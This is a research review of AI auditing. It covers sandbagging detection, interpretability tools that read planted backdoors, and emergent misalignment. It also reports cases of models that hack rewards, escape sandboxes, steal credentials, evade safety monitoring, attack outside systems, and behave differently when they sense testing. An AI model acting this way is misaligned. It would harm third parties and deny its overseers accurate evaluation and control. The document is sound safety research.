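In an easier trial contest, the honest models had no distracting habits and the auditors made no false accusations. Taylor and colleagues conclude that such habits make false accusations much harder to avoid. They are probably right, but the habits can't explain every mistake, because the third honest model in the main contest had none. It was a copy of a small Llama model that the first team had padded to look larger. The auditors were 95% confident that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected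 a model of its apparent size to do better.

Oak, the sandbagger with the harmless habits, comes closest to testing whether a conspicuous behavior hides a harmful one. It underperformed only on a set of computer security problems. Before they could train the models, the auditors were 93% confident, correctly, that Oak was a sandbagger. But they were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, which was wrong, and only 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the security problems. By the end of the contest, their confidence that Oak was a sandbagger at all had fallen to 49%. There was no version of Oak without the habits, so it is impossible to tell whether the habits made the sandbagging easier or harder to detect.

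### A loud behavior next to a quiet one

Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors are less likely to find a subtle harmful behavior when the model also has a conspicuous harmless one, with the harmful behavior appearing equally often either way. Such an effect is plausible, because the Petri summaries cut detection of one behavior by more than a third without changing the model. But an agent may treat a strange habit it notices itself differently from a list of alarming summaries.

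Shenoy and colleagues have built models with almost the right design. To help train their adapter, they planted 56 harmful behaviors in separate models and gave many of those models one or two harmless distractors, such as starting every statement with a made-up time of day and weather report. They divided the models into four groups according to the mix of training examples:

| Models | Harmful behavior | Harmless distractors | Neither |
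|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | None | 25% |
| 14 | 38% | 37% (one behavior) | 25% |
| 14 | 25% | 25% (one behavior) | 50% |
| 14 | 25% | 50% (two behaviors) | 25% |

Comparing the first group with the others wouldn't isolate the effect of the distractors, because the models with distractors also had a smaller share of harmful examples and may have learned the harmful behavior less well. The last two groups have the same share of harmful examples, but each group has a different set of harmful behaviors, and some behaviors are easier to find than others. Shenoy and colleagues used the models to train the adapter, so they didn't need to match the groups.

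A conspicuous planted behavior might help an auditor find others. A model that opens every answer with an invented weather report has clearly had unusual training, and an auditor who notices this may search more carefully for other planted behaviors. But an auditor who is looking for only one behavior may decide that the weather report is the one they were looking for and stop searching.

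## What do shared representations do to tools that read a model's internals?

White-box tools can sometimes find a planted behavior that the model would deny when questioned. But simple geometry predicts that when the same activations carry two behaviors, a tool can misidentify one as the other or detect only the stronger. Most tests of these tools used models with one planted behavior each, so there is little direct evidence of how a second behavior would affect the tools.

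### Behaviors as directions

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which has French and German backdoors, each list contains 4,096 numbers and describes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often assume that a network represents concepts as directions in this space. For example, the further the activations extend along the direction for French, the more strongly the model is representing French.

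A planted behavior can correspond to a direction in the model's activations too. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting the model's average activations without the behavior from its average activations with it. They can then add the direction to the activations and see whether the behavior appears. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check with a model trained on false facts about baking. They found a direction specific to the trained model and added it to the original model. The original normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when they added the direction.

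A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than that. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, but the features then interfere with one another somewhat when several are active. Elhage and colleagues studied this arrangement, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

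The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once, because the interference can then be small. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, they typically disturb the reading of another feature by √100 × 0.016 = 0.16.

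Two planted behaviors are therefore unlikely to overlap much by accident. A large overlap would more likely come from related meanings or similar training data. Flattery and deference to mistaken users could easily overlap, while flattery and a preference for Italian food probably wouldn't.

### Two ways to misread A

Suppose deference has direction A and flattery has direction B, both of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A probe for deference measures how far the activations extend along A. If the model is flattering the user at strength 1 and not deferring at all, the probe gives

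B · A = 0.6.

An auditor who treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign of deference would report a behavior that isn't there. If the cosine were −0.6, the flattery would lower the reading for real deference at strength 1 to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the auditor would miss it.

An auditor who knows both directions can correct for the overlap. Let a and b be the true strengths of deference and flattery. The two probes read r_A = a + 0.6b and r_B = 0.6a + b, so

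a = (r_A − 0.6 r_B) / (1 − 0.6²).

When only flattery is present, r_A is 0.6 and r_B is 1, and the formula correctly gives a = 0. But an auditor who hasn't discovered the flattery has no second probe, and so can't use the formula.

Behaviors at right angles can cause trouble too, if one is much stronger. Suppose that training added A at strength 1 and B at strength 3, so the activation difference is d = A + 3B. Its cosine with A is

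1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32,

while its cosine with B is 0.95. A tool that translates d into words would mostly produce words about B. A probe for A would still read 1, exactly as it would without B. The stronger behavior therefore hides the weaker one only from an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for, but that is the usual situation in an audit.

Finding B can also help the auditor find A. After estimating B's direction, the auditor can remove everything along it from d and read what remains. If the estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, some of B remains, with a strength of 3 × sin 10° = 0.52, but the remainder now has a cosine of 0.89 with A. If A and B overlap, the subtraction also removes part of A. With a cosine of 0.6 between them, 80% of A's length is left.

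### Reading an average difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a tool much like the second example. They ran the original and trained versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the trained model's activations as it answered ordinary requests. With the averages added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

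An AI agent used the results to work out what researchers had trained into each of 33 models, such as a set of false facts, bad medical advice or a love of cats. With five queries to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. An agent with 50 queries but no activation differences identified the broad subject for 39% and reached that detail score on 1%.

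These are strong results for models with one planted behavior. With several, the average would be the sum of each behavior's contribution, and the strongest could dominate it. The closest evidence comes from another experiment in the same paper, where Minder and colleagues replaced the original chat model in the comparison with its predecessor from before chat training. They did this for five sets of false facts in each of two models. The difference then included all the chat training as well as the false facts, yet the agent did about as well as before. They conclude that the effect of the narrow training dominates that of the broader chat training.

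That looks like A + 3B, with chat training as A. But the researchers also found that chat training leaves few or no readable traces even on its own, so there may have been little for the false facts to mask. The experiment shows that a strong signal stays readable when a broad one is added, but not that a stronger planted behavior hides one that is readable alone.

A second behavior might also weaken the trace left by the first. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are so clear because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. If half the examples teach flattery and half teach cheating on code tests, neither subject appears in all of them. Each trace could then be fainter than in a model with only one behavior, just as traces are fainter when researchers mix unrelated text into the training data. The clearest remaining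 trace might come from something the examples share by accident, such as the fictional assistant's name.

Auditors could counter this by comparing averages from different kinds of prompt. Flattery should contribute more when a user asks for feedback on a poem, and cheating more when a user asks for code. Subtracting one average from the other would cancel what they have in common.

### Dictionaries of features

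A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary with more directions than the activations have dimensions, and reconstructs each set of activations from only a few of those directions. Ideally, flattery and deference would each have its own feature, even if their directions overlapped.

Training an autoencoder to keep few features active can merge behaviors, though. If two planted behaviors, A and B, almost always appear together, one feature pointing along A + B can represent both, with a lower training penalty than two active features. The auditor would then see a single behavior. A shared feature can be correct, because the behaviors may have a common cause, as the 52 habits in Anthropic's model do. The auditor can't tell from the feature alone which case applies. An autoencoder trained before the planting may also lack a feature for the new behavior and represent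 it with the nearest ones available.

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, usually one from before the behaviors were planted and one from after. Each feature has two versions of its direction, one per model. If the versions are about equally long, both models use the feature. If the trained model's version is much longer, that model's training probably introduced or strengthened the feature. Kassem and colleagues explain that ordinary crosscoders often miss planted behaviors because they are trained to reproduce all the activations. Common features matter much more for reproducing activations than a small change caused by narrow training.

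Their own version, Delta-Crosscoder, reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and trains these features to reproduce the activation difference Δ. Let z be the activity of the reserved features, and let W_after and W_before hold their directions in the two models. The added training term is

‖Δ − (W_after − W_before) z‖².

Kassem and colleagues tested ten single-behavior models and found at least one feature in each that they could link to the planted behavior. They checked the features by adding and subtracting them and by examining the texts that activated them most. Three older kinds of crosscoder worked on four to six of the ten models. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

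With two behaviors, the squared error in this formula would favor the stronger one. The squared length of A + 3B is 10, with 9 from B and 1 from A, so if the dictionary had only one feature left, it would learn B. Frequency also matters, because training sums the error over many tokens. If B is active on 1% of tokens and A on 20%, B contributes 0.09 per token on average and A contributes 0.20, so the dictionary would learn A first. A crosscoder might therefore miss a dramatic behavior that is rarely triggered.

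The number of features is also a poor guide to the number of planted behaviors. The models with false facts each had one main feature. A model trained to hint at the secret word "gold" had two, one that made it cautious and one that made it speak in riddles. The models trained on bad advice also had two, one for harmful answers and one for refusals. An auditor could easily conclude that each model with two features had two planted behaviors.

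The auditor could also count too few behaviors. When Kassem and colleagues added the main feature of a model trained on bad medical advice, the model often made risky financial suggestions instead. If researchers planted bad medical and bad financial advice together, one feature might account for both. Kassem and colleagues also examined only the three most distinctive features in each model, which would be too few for a model with five unrelated behaviors.

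### Asking an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles that auditors can question in plain language by training adapters for copies of the models they wanted to study. To show the oracle an activation vector v, they add it at a placeholder token whose own activations are h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Dividing by ‖v‖ keeps only the vector's direction. This lets one oracle read vectors of very different sizes, but it makes the second example worse. The oracle receives A at full strength if the activation difference is A alone, but it receives 0.32A + 0.95B if the difference is A + 3B. Adding B cuts the signal for A by about two thirds, even though A is just as strong in the audited model.

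The results again come mainly from models with one planted behavior. On 20 models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On six models trained to give bad advice, it did about as well as the average-difference method. Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic training would change a model in richer ways than the training in these single-behavior examples. They also found that the oracle is often wrong and usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

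One of their tests did plant many things in each model, but these were facts rather than behaviors. Each model learned six facts about each of 100 fictional people. The oracle recovered about 14% of the facts in open models from prompts that contained only a person's name, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The audited models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people. We can't tell whether the oracle's score was low because the 600 facts interfered with one another, since there was no model with only a few facts for comparison. The models also did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may have stored the facts in a way that made them hard to read from a name.

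An auditor can ask an oracle about A directly, which a list of words doesn't allow. This might recover A even when B would dominate the answer to an open question. But an oracle that rarely expresses uncertainty may also confirm behaviors that aren't there. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes false and vague answers as known problems. It also discusses oracles that infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Such an oracle would find only behaviors visible in the conversation, but the auditor needs a white-box tool to find the ones the model is concealing.

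Training the oracle on the audited model itself might seem likely to help, but it can do the reverse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, gave copies of Qwen3-8B secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on their activations. On models trained only on the guessing game and willing to give hints, the results were:

| The oracle's training used activations from | Secret word recovered |
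|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Some of the loss comes from training on any such model, since a different secret word also lowered the score. The further drop to 35% is specific to the word the oracle encountered throughout training. Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect that word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present there but missing from the answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word.

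An oracle trained on a model with several planted behaviors might develop the same blind spot for behaviors that are always present. It could report an occasional insult but treat constant flattery as normal. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles should avoid this problem because they were trained only on activations from the original models.

### The same heads, but a different direction

Two studies of the backdoors in the Gaperon models seem to disagree about how much a planted behavior shares with the rest of the model. In the first, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter most when a trigger makes the model switch language. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation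 became. They then found the heads that matter when the preceding text is in French or German and there is no trigger.

Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language. Two random sets of ten would rarely share even one. The French and German triggers also shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. This overlap fits the removal experiments, in which the two language backdoors tended to disappear together.

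The second study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classify the activations from about layer 17 to layer 26 as English. Yet disrupting these activations stops the switch to French, so they must be carrying the trigger's signal. The feed-forward block in the last layer then turns the signal into French and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

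Both results can hold because the first study compares components and the second compares directions. An attention head uses one set of weights to read activations and another to write its output, so it can pick up a signal that looks nothing like ordinary French and still produce the output it would produce for French text. The depths are also compatible, since three of the most clearly shared heads in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. The signal may travel separately through most of the network and join the normal route to French near the end.

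Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 84% of the effect to the last feed-forward block and the attention in layer 17, which leaves little to attribute to those three late heads. But the two teams measured the effect differently, so the percentages may not be comparable.

The evidence for a separate direction is also weaker than the evidence for shared heads. Kulumba and colleagues found that ordinary French has no stable direction of its own in layers 16 to 29, so they couldn't confirm that the trigger's signal is at right angles to it. A simpler explanation for the probe results is that the probes may have detected the language of the text so far. The researchers trained them on French and English sentences, then applied them to English text followed by a few Latin words, so "English" would be a reasonable answer.

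Sharing a head affects an auditor differently from sharing a direction. Lasnier and colleagues found that the most important shared head's outputs for French and German pointed in almost unrelated directions. A probe could therefore distinguish the two, even though switching off the head might affect both. If other planted behaviors work this way, a tool that reads activations could distinguish behaviors that researchers can't remove separately.

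The best layer to read would also depend on the auditor's question. Middle layers might show which trigger is active, while late layers would show the response but perhaps not its cause. Minder et al., Kassem et al. and Karvonen et al. all read mainly from middle layers. A probe for the eventual response could miss a signal like the French trigger's there.

### One shift for every input

Behaviors planted by a single adapter may be especially hard to tell apart. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, divided an adapter's effect into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. When activations z reach a weight matrix, the adapter adds BAz to the output, where B and A are now its two thin matrices. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, then

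BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ).

The first term is a constant shift. The researchers tested how much it matters in 18 language models, using adapters for 17 tasks (such as answering science questions) and nine behaviors (such as answering in a particular language or persona). Keeping only the constant shift preserved 85% of the adapters' gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviors.

With the constant shift removed, the adapters still kept 61% of their gain on the tasks and 33% on the behaviors that require the same language, persona or format every time. The varying part can therefore contribute more than the 15% one might infer from the earlier figures, because each part can produce some of the same gain as the other.

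A large constant shift would help explain why Minder and colleagues found traces of the training in unrelated texts. On six tasks, an adapter that was active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of its gain, while one active only during the answer kept 12%. An auditor might therefore learn more from activations on the prompt than from those on the reply.

Gröger and colleagues gave each adapter one task or behavior, so this example with two behaviors is an inference. Suppose an adapter's constant shift at some layer is F + 3C, where F is the shift for flattery and C is the shift for cheating. This part of the activation difference would contain the two in the same proportions on every prompt, so an auditor couldn't separate them by trying more prompts. F + 3C is also the sum of 2F + C and 2C − F, and nothing in the vector itself favors dividing it into F and 3C instead.

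The auditor would have to use the part of the adapter's effect that varies. That part should differ between prompts that invite flattery and coding prompts. The proportions may also change between layers, since each layer has its own shift. Backdoors might be easier to separate than broad tendencies. When Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, the constant shift alone kept only 74% of the gain. A backdoor that links three rare words to a response is similarly arbitrary, so it probably depends more on the varying part.

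Two shifts can also interfere with the behaviors themselves. Gröger and colleagues trained constant shifts directly and then rotated them. Across the nine behaviors, a shift typically kept half its gain after a rotation of up to 50 degrees. But rotating the shift for one language, persona or format toward the shift for another removed half the gain at just 26 degrees. A 26-degree rotation leaves 90% of the shift's strength in its original direction, and weakening a shift by that much normally reduces its gain only slightly. Most of the loss must therefore come from adding the other behavior. Some of these behaviors may compete because a model can't follow both at once, as with two languages, so flattery and cheating might interfere less. Where behaviors do interfere, the first would become both rarer and harder to read, and an auditor who hadn't measured how often it was expressed could mistake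 this for masking.

Researchers could test the inference about shared adapters by training one adapter for flattery, one for cheating and one for both, then comparing their constant shifts. If the shift from the combined adapter is close to the sum of the other two shifts, the simple geometry predicts well what a tool will read. If it points in a different direction, training the behaviors together has changed how the model represents them, and probes built from the single-behavior models may fail on the combined model.

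## How entangled are unwanted behaviors in frontier models?

Training a language model to do one narrow bad thing can make it do many others, so at least some unwanted behaviors have common causes. Researchers found this in experiments where they chose the training. The evidence on models that companies release is mostly test scores, which suggest several loosely connected groups of behaviors more than a single underlying fault.

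### From insecure code to violent advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers contained only code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman when asked what to do about an annoying husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

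Their controls show that the flawed code alone is not enough. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent matters, since hiding flaws in a stranger's program is malicious but supplying them on request is helpful.

Another control used models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They did comply, but they didn't develop the broad misbehavior seen in the models trained on insecure code. Those models typically still refused openly harmful requests but volunteered harmful answers to innocent ones.

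The spread that researchers measure also depends on the format of their prompts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using answers from a model told to be "evil and misaligned". The answers contained only numbers, though ones like 666 and 911 came up often. The resulting models misbehaved most when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, asking for answers as Python strings raised the misalignment rate of every model trained on insecure code, including some that had looked normal before. A fault that appears narrow may therefore prove broader when researchers change the prompt format.

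### A villain in the training data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

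Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers again produced broad misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect the training strengthened something the model already had.

To find out what it was, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity also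 separated every misaligned model in this comparison from every aligned one.

They attribute this to the characters the model learned from ordinary text, some of which are nasty. Nasty characters give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes them more active. The same characters also lie, threaten people and recommend crimes, so the model picks up those habits too. Bad car advice and praise for crime would then be entangled through a common cause, much like the 52 habits planted in Anthropic's model.

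Later work on open models supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They traced the important features back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

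These steering results need a comparison with random directions, because disturbing a network in almost any direction can change its behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares each intervention with a random set of directions of the same size. It also identifies the persona directions before the model is misaligned, so they can be tested as a cause of the misalignment. Directions taken from a model that already misbehaves could be a result of it.

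### One persona or several

The toxic persona feature doesn't control every unwanted behavior. Adding it to GPT-4o led to more recommendations to break the law but not to more factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more factual errors. The directions of the strongest features overlapped more than random directions do but were clearly distinct. Wang and colleagues also compared models trained on different bad datasets and found that each had its own mixture of misbehaviors. For example, the models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give the user harmful advice. No model's mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

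Unwanted behaviors seem to have several overlapping causes. Some researchers start with a trait and look for its direction in a model's activations. Betley and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which can raise or lower emergent misalignment when added to or subtracted from the activations, during training or afterwards. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used the same method to find vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared these with the 131,072 features in a dictionary trained on both Llama and Qwen3-8B. The feature closest to the sycophancy vector had a cosine of only 0.38 with it, which accounts for 0.38², or about 14%, of the vector's squared length. The closest matches for evil and hallucination were even weaker.

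Jiralerspong and Bricken could nevertheless translate the sycophancy vector into Qwen by combining several features that the two models share, and the result made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Sycophancy may therefore be a combination of features, and two traits could overlap because they have some features in common. Even then, training one trait might not strengthen the other, so researchers have to train one and measure both to find out.

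Wang and colleagues' attempts to reverse the misalignment are closer to such a test. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o trained on insecure code on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Health advice therefore removed most of the broad misbehavior while leaving more of the coding habit, although both came from the same training.

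Monitoring the shared cause may reveal a problem before any unwanted behavior appears. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of good and bad health advice, it became misaligned once 25% of the examples were bad. With code, it took 75%. The toxic persona was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model still scored zero for misalignment.

### Cheating in real training environments

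Training data with hidden code flaws or deliberately bad advice is rather artificial, and reward hacking is a more realistic starting point. A model hacks its reward when it learns during reinforcement learning to score highly by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run.

A small share of bad training examples may be enough to start an unwanted behavior that later spreads. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) uses arithmetic tasks with two checks, a test that the model can cheat and a check of the mathematics, so that cheating can be counted exactly. When 1% of the examples in the initial fine-tuning showed cheating, models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

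In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model, which they named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security exercises, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task, and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it.

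The researchers chose environments with known loopholes, while a normal training run at Anthropic includes a lot of work to find and close them. They describe the result as a plausible proxy for a run without that work. The attacks took place in simulations, although Hacker-Opus attacked one outside system after describing it as real. The comparison with the starting model also can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much additional training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) controls for the extra training in a much smaller experiment with 103 coding problems, where some models train in the same environment with its loopholes closed.

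Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. It appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, and one of the team writes that its misalignment is very hard to see in ordinary behavioral evaluations. Its unwanted behaviors vary, but almost all of them are ways of getting a high score. This aim is a different kind of common cause from a toxic persona, which should also show up in casual conversation. It resembles the aim behind the 52 planted habits, except that nobody wrote documents describing it.

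Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment with reward hacking fits this pattern. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. But it deceived, invented facts and sabotaged oversight more often, and its toxic persona feature was somewhat more active. An auditor who used only the standard questions would conclude that the cheating had not spread to other behavior.

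Researchers have had mixed success in breaking the link between cheating and worse behavior. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, explicitly requesting insecure code was enough to keep the misbehavior from spreading. Qi and colleagues recommend a related method, inoculation prompting, among other measures. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether synthetic documents could have the same effect. Its models first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being well aligned, but the cheating still led to broader misalignment. Context attached to each training example may work better than a general belief acquired beforehand.

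Released models also cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reviews reports of agents that hard-code answers to tests and reason openly about fooling the grader. It is harder to establish whether the same training also caused the more serious incidents. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for recent cyberattacks by AI agents. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not revealed signs of misalignment that severe.

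### Suppressing the sense of being tested

If models behave well because they recognize that they are being tested, evaluation awareness is entangled with every behavior that audits measure. Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a comparison of the model's internal representations over the course of training, made to track how evaluation awareness emerged.

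Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and then measured its behavior. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card as finding "modest increases" in some forms of misbehavior. The newsletter post *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards* makes the effect sound larger, saying the model became significantly more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Both may be right if compliance with harmful requests was the behavior that changed most.

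Suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made it more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's card. If recognizing tests had been holding back all misbehavior, all of these should have increased. Compliance with harmful requests changed separately from the behaviors a model starts on its own, as it did in Betley and colleagues' controls. Anthropic uses a similar division in its summer 2026 simulations of 14 frontier models, classing failures as either harmful compliance or agentic misalignment. Other models may react differently to the suppression, though, and a behavior that is already very rare in tests may need a stronger intervention to appear.

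The same notes describe a chart of six steering conditions in which evaluation awareness and misbehavior generally rise together. If awareness made the model behave better, we would expect misbehavior to fall as awareness rose. The chart has only six points, each a different intervention that may have had side effects, so it can't show whether awareness influences misbehavior or the reverse.

Newer cards report more awareness of being tested without a matching change in behavior. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model talks about being tested significantly more than earlier models, and its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior.

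OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed figures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 34 serious misalignment flags to Sol's 73, a drop of 53%. Stated awareness of an evaluation can't explain this improvement, because the drop was about 57% when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned one.

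Unspoken awareness still could. The same card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Donnelly and colleagues' planted model showed how large the gap between recognizing a test and mentioning it can be. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness and so little time to test.

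### Scores that fall together

Many of Astra's scores improved over Sol's. In simulated office work without special instructions, Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions was 6.8%, compared with 38.0% for Sol. Data leaks fell from 14.1% to 4.3%, and unauthorized messages to outsiders fell from 12.9% to 1.7%. An improvement in one underlying disposition might explain these changes.

Rates of two unwanted behaviors can be correlated across models even if the behaviors share no mechanism inside the network. Suppose a company releases three models that flatter users in 30%, 20% and 10% of conversations and cheat on code in 15%, 10% and 5%. The two rates are perfectly correlated, but both could also fall with each release because the company wrote separate training data against each behavior. A shared grader can also link scores. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out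 that the evaluators for that model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The scores don't always move together. In OpenAI's replay, Astra had fewer minor flags than Sol for deception and reward hacking, but more for searching for credentials. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy but slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralizing. Those two behaviors might be inversely linked, if training against flattery makes a model harsher. Only an experiment that changed flattery alone could show this.

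Changing one model's instructions is a simple experiment of that kind. When OpenAI told Sol to ask for approval before certain actions, such as purchases, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. If both behaviors came from a general disregard for users' wishes, the instruction left much of that disregard in place.

Whether Astra stays within set limits also depends on the setting. OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra similarly difficult challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples, sometimes inventing identities to win the developers'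 trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The Institute doesn't yet know how much a suspicion that the environment was simulated affected Astra's behavior. Such an effect could make the attacks weaker evidence about real situations.

Apollo saw the same sensitivity to context in a test where Astra labeled data for AI welfare research. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate.

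### Faults that stayed narrow

Some faults that nobody planted have also stayed confined to a few subjects. Wang and colleagues found that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, which never had safety training, sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users unprompted. It scored 7% on their misalignment questions because of this and a few similar problems, but was otherwise not misaligned. Further training on harmless human-written text made the fault worse.

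Ordinary human mistakes also seem less likely than synthetic ones to cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. This matters because real training data contains many honest mistakes and much less text from models instructed to be wrong.

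Faults may spread so widely in researchers' experiments because a broad fault is easier to learn than a narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a summary of other researchers' work, reports that general misalignment fits the training examples better than a narrow version does and is more stable when disturbed. On this account, models can learn the narrow version but tend not to unless something rewards them for behaving normally elsewhere. Commercial training provides that reward because it consists mostly of examples of good behavior, so a released model could have several narrow faults where a research model would have one broad fault.

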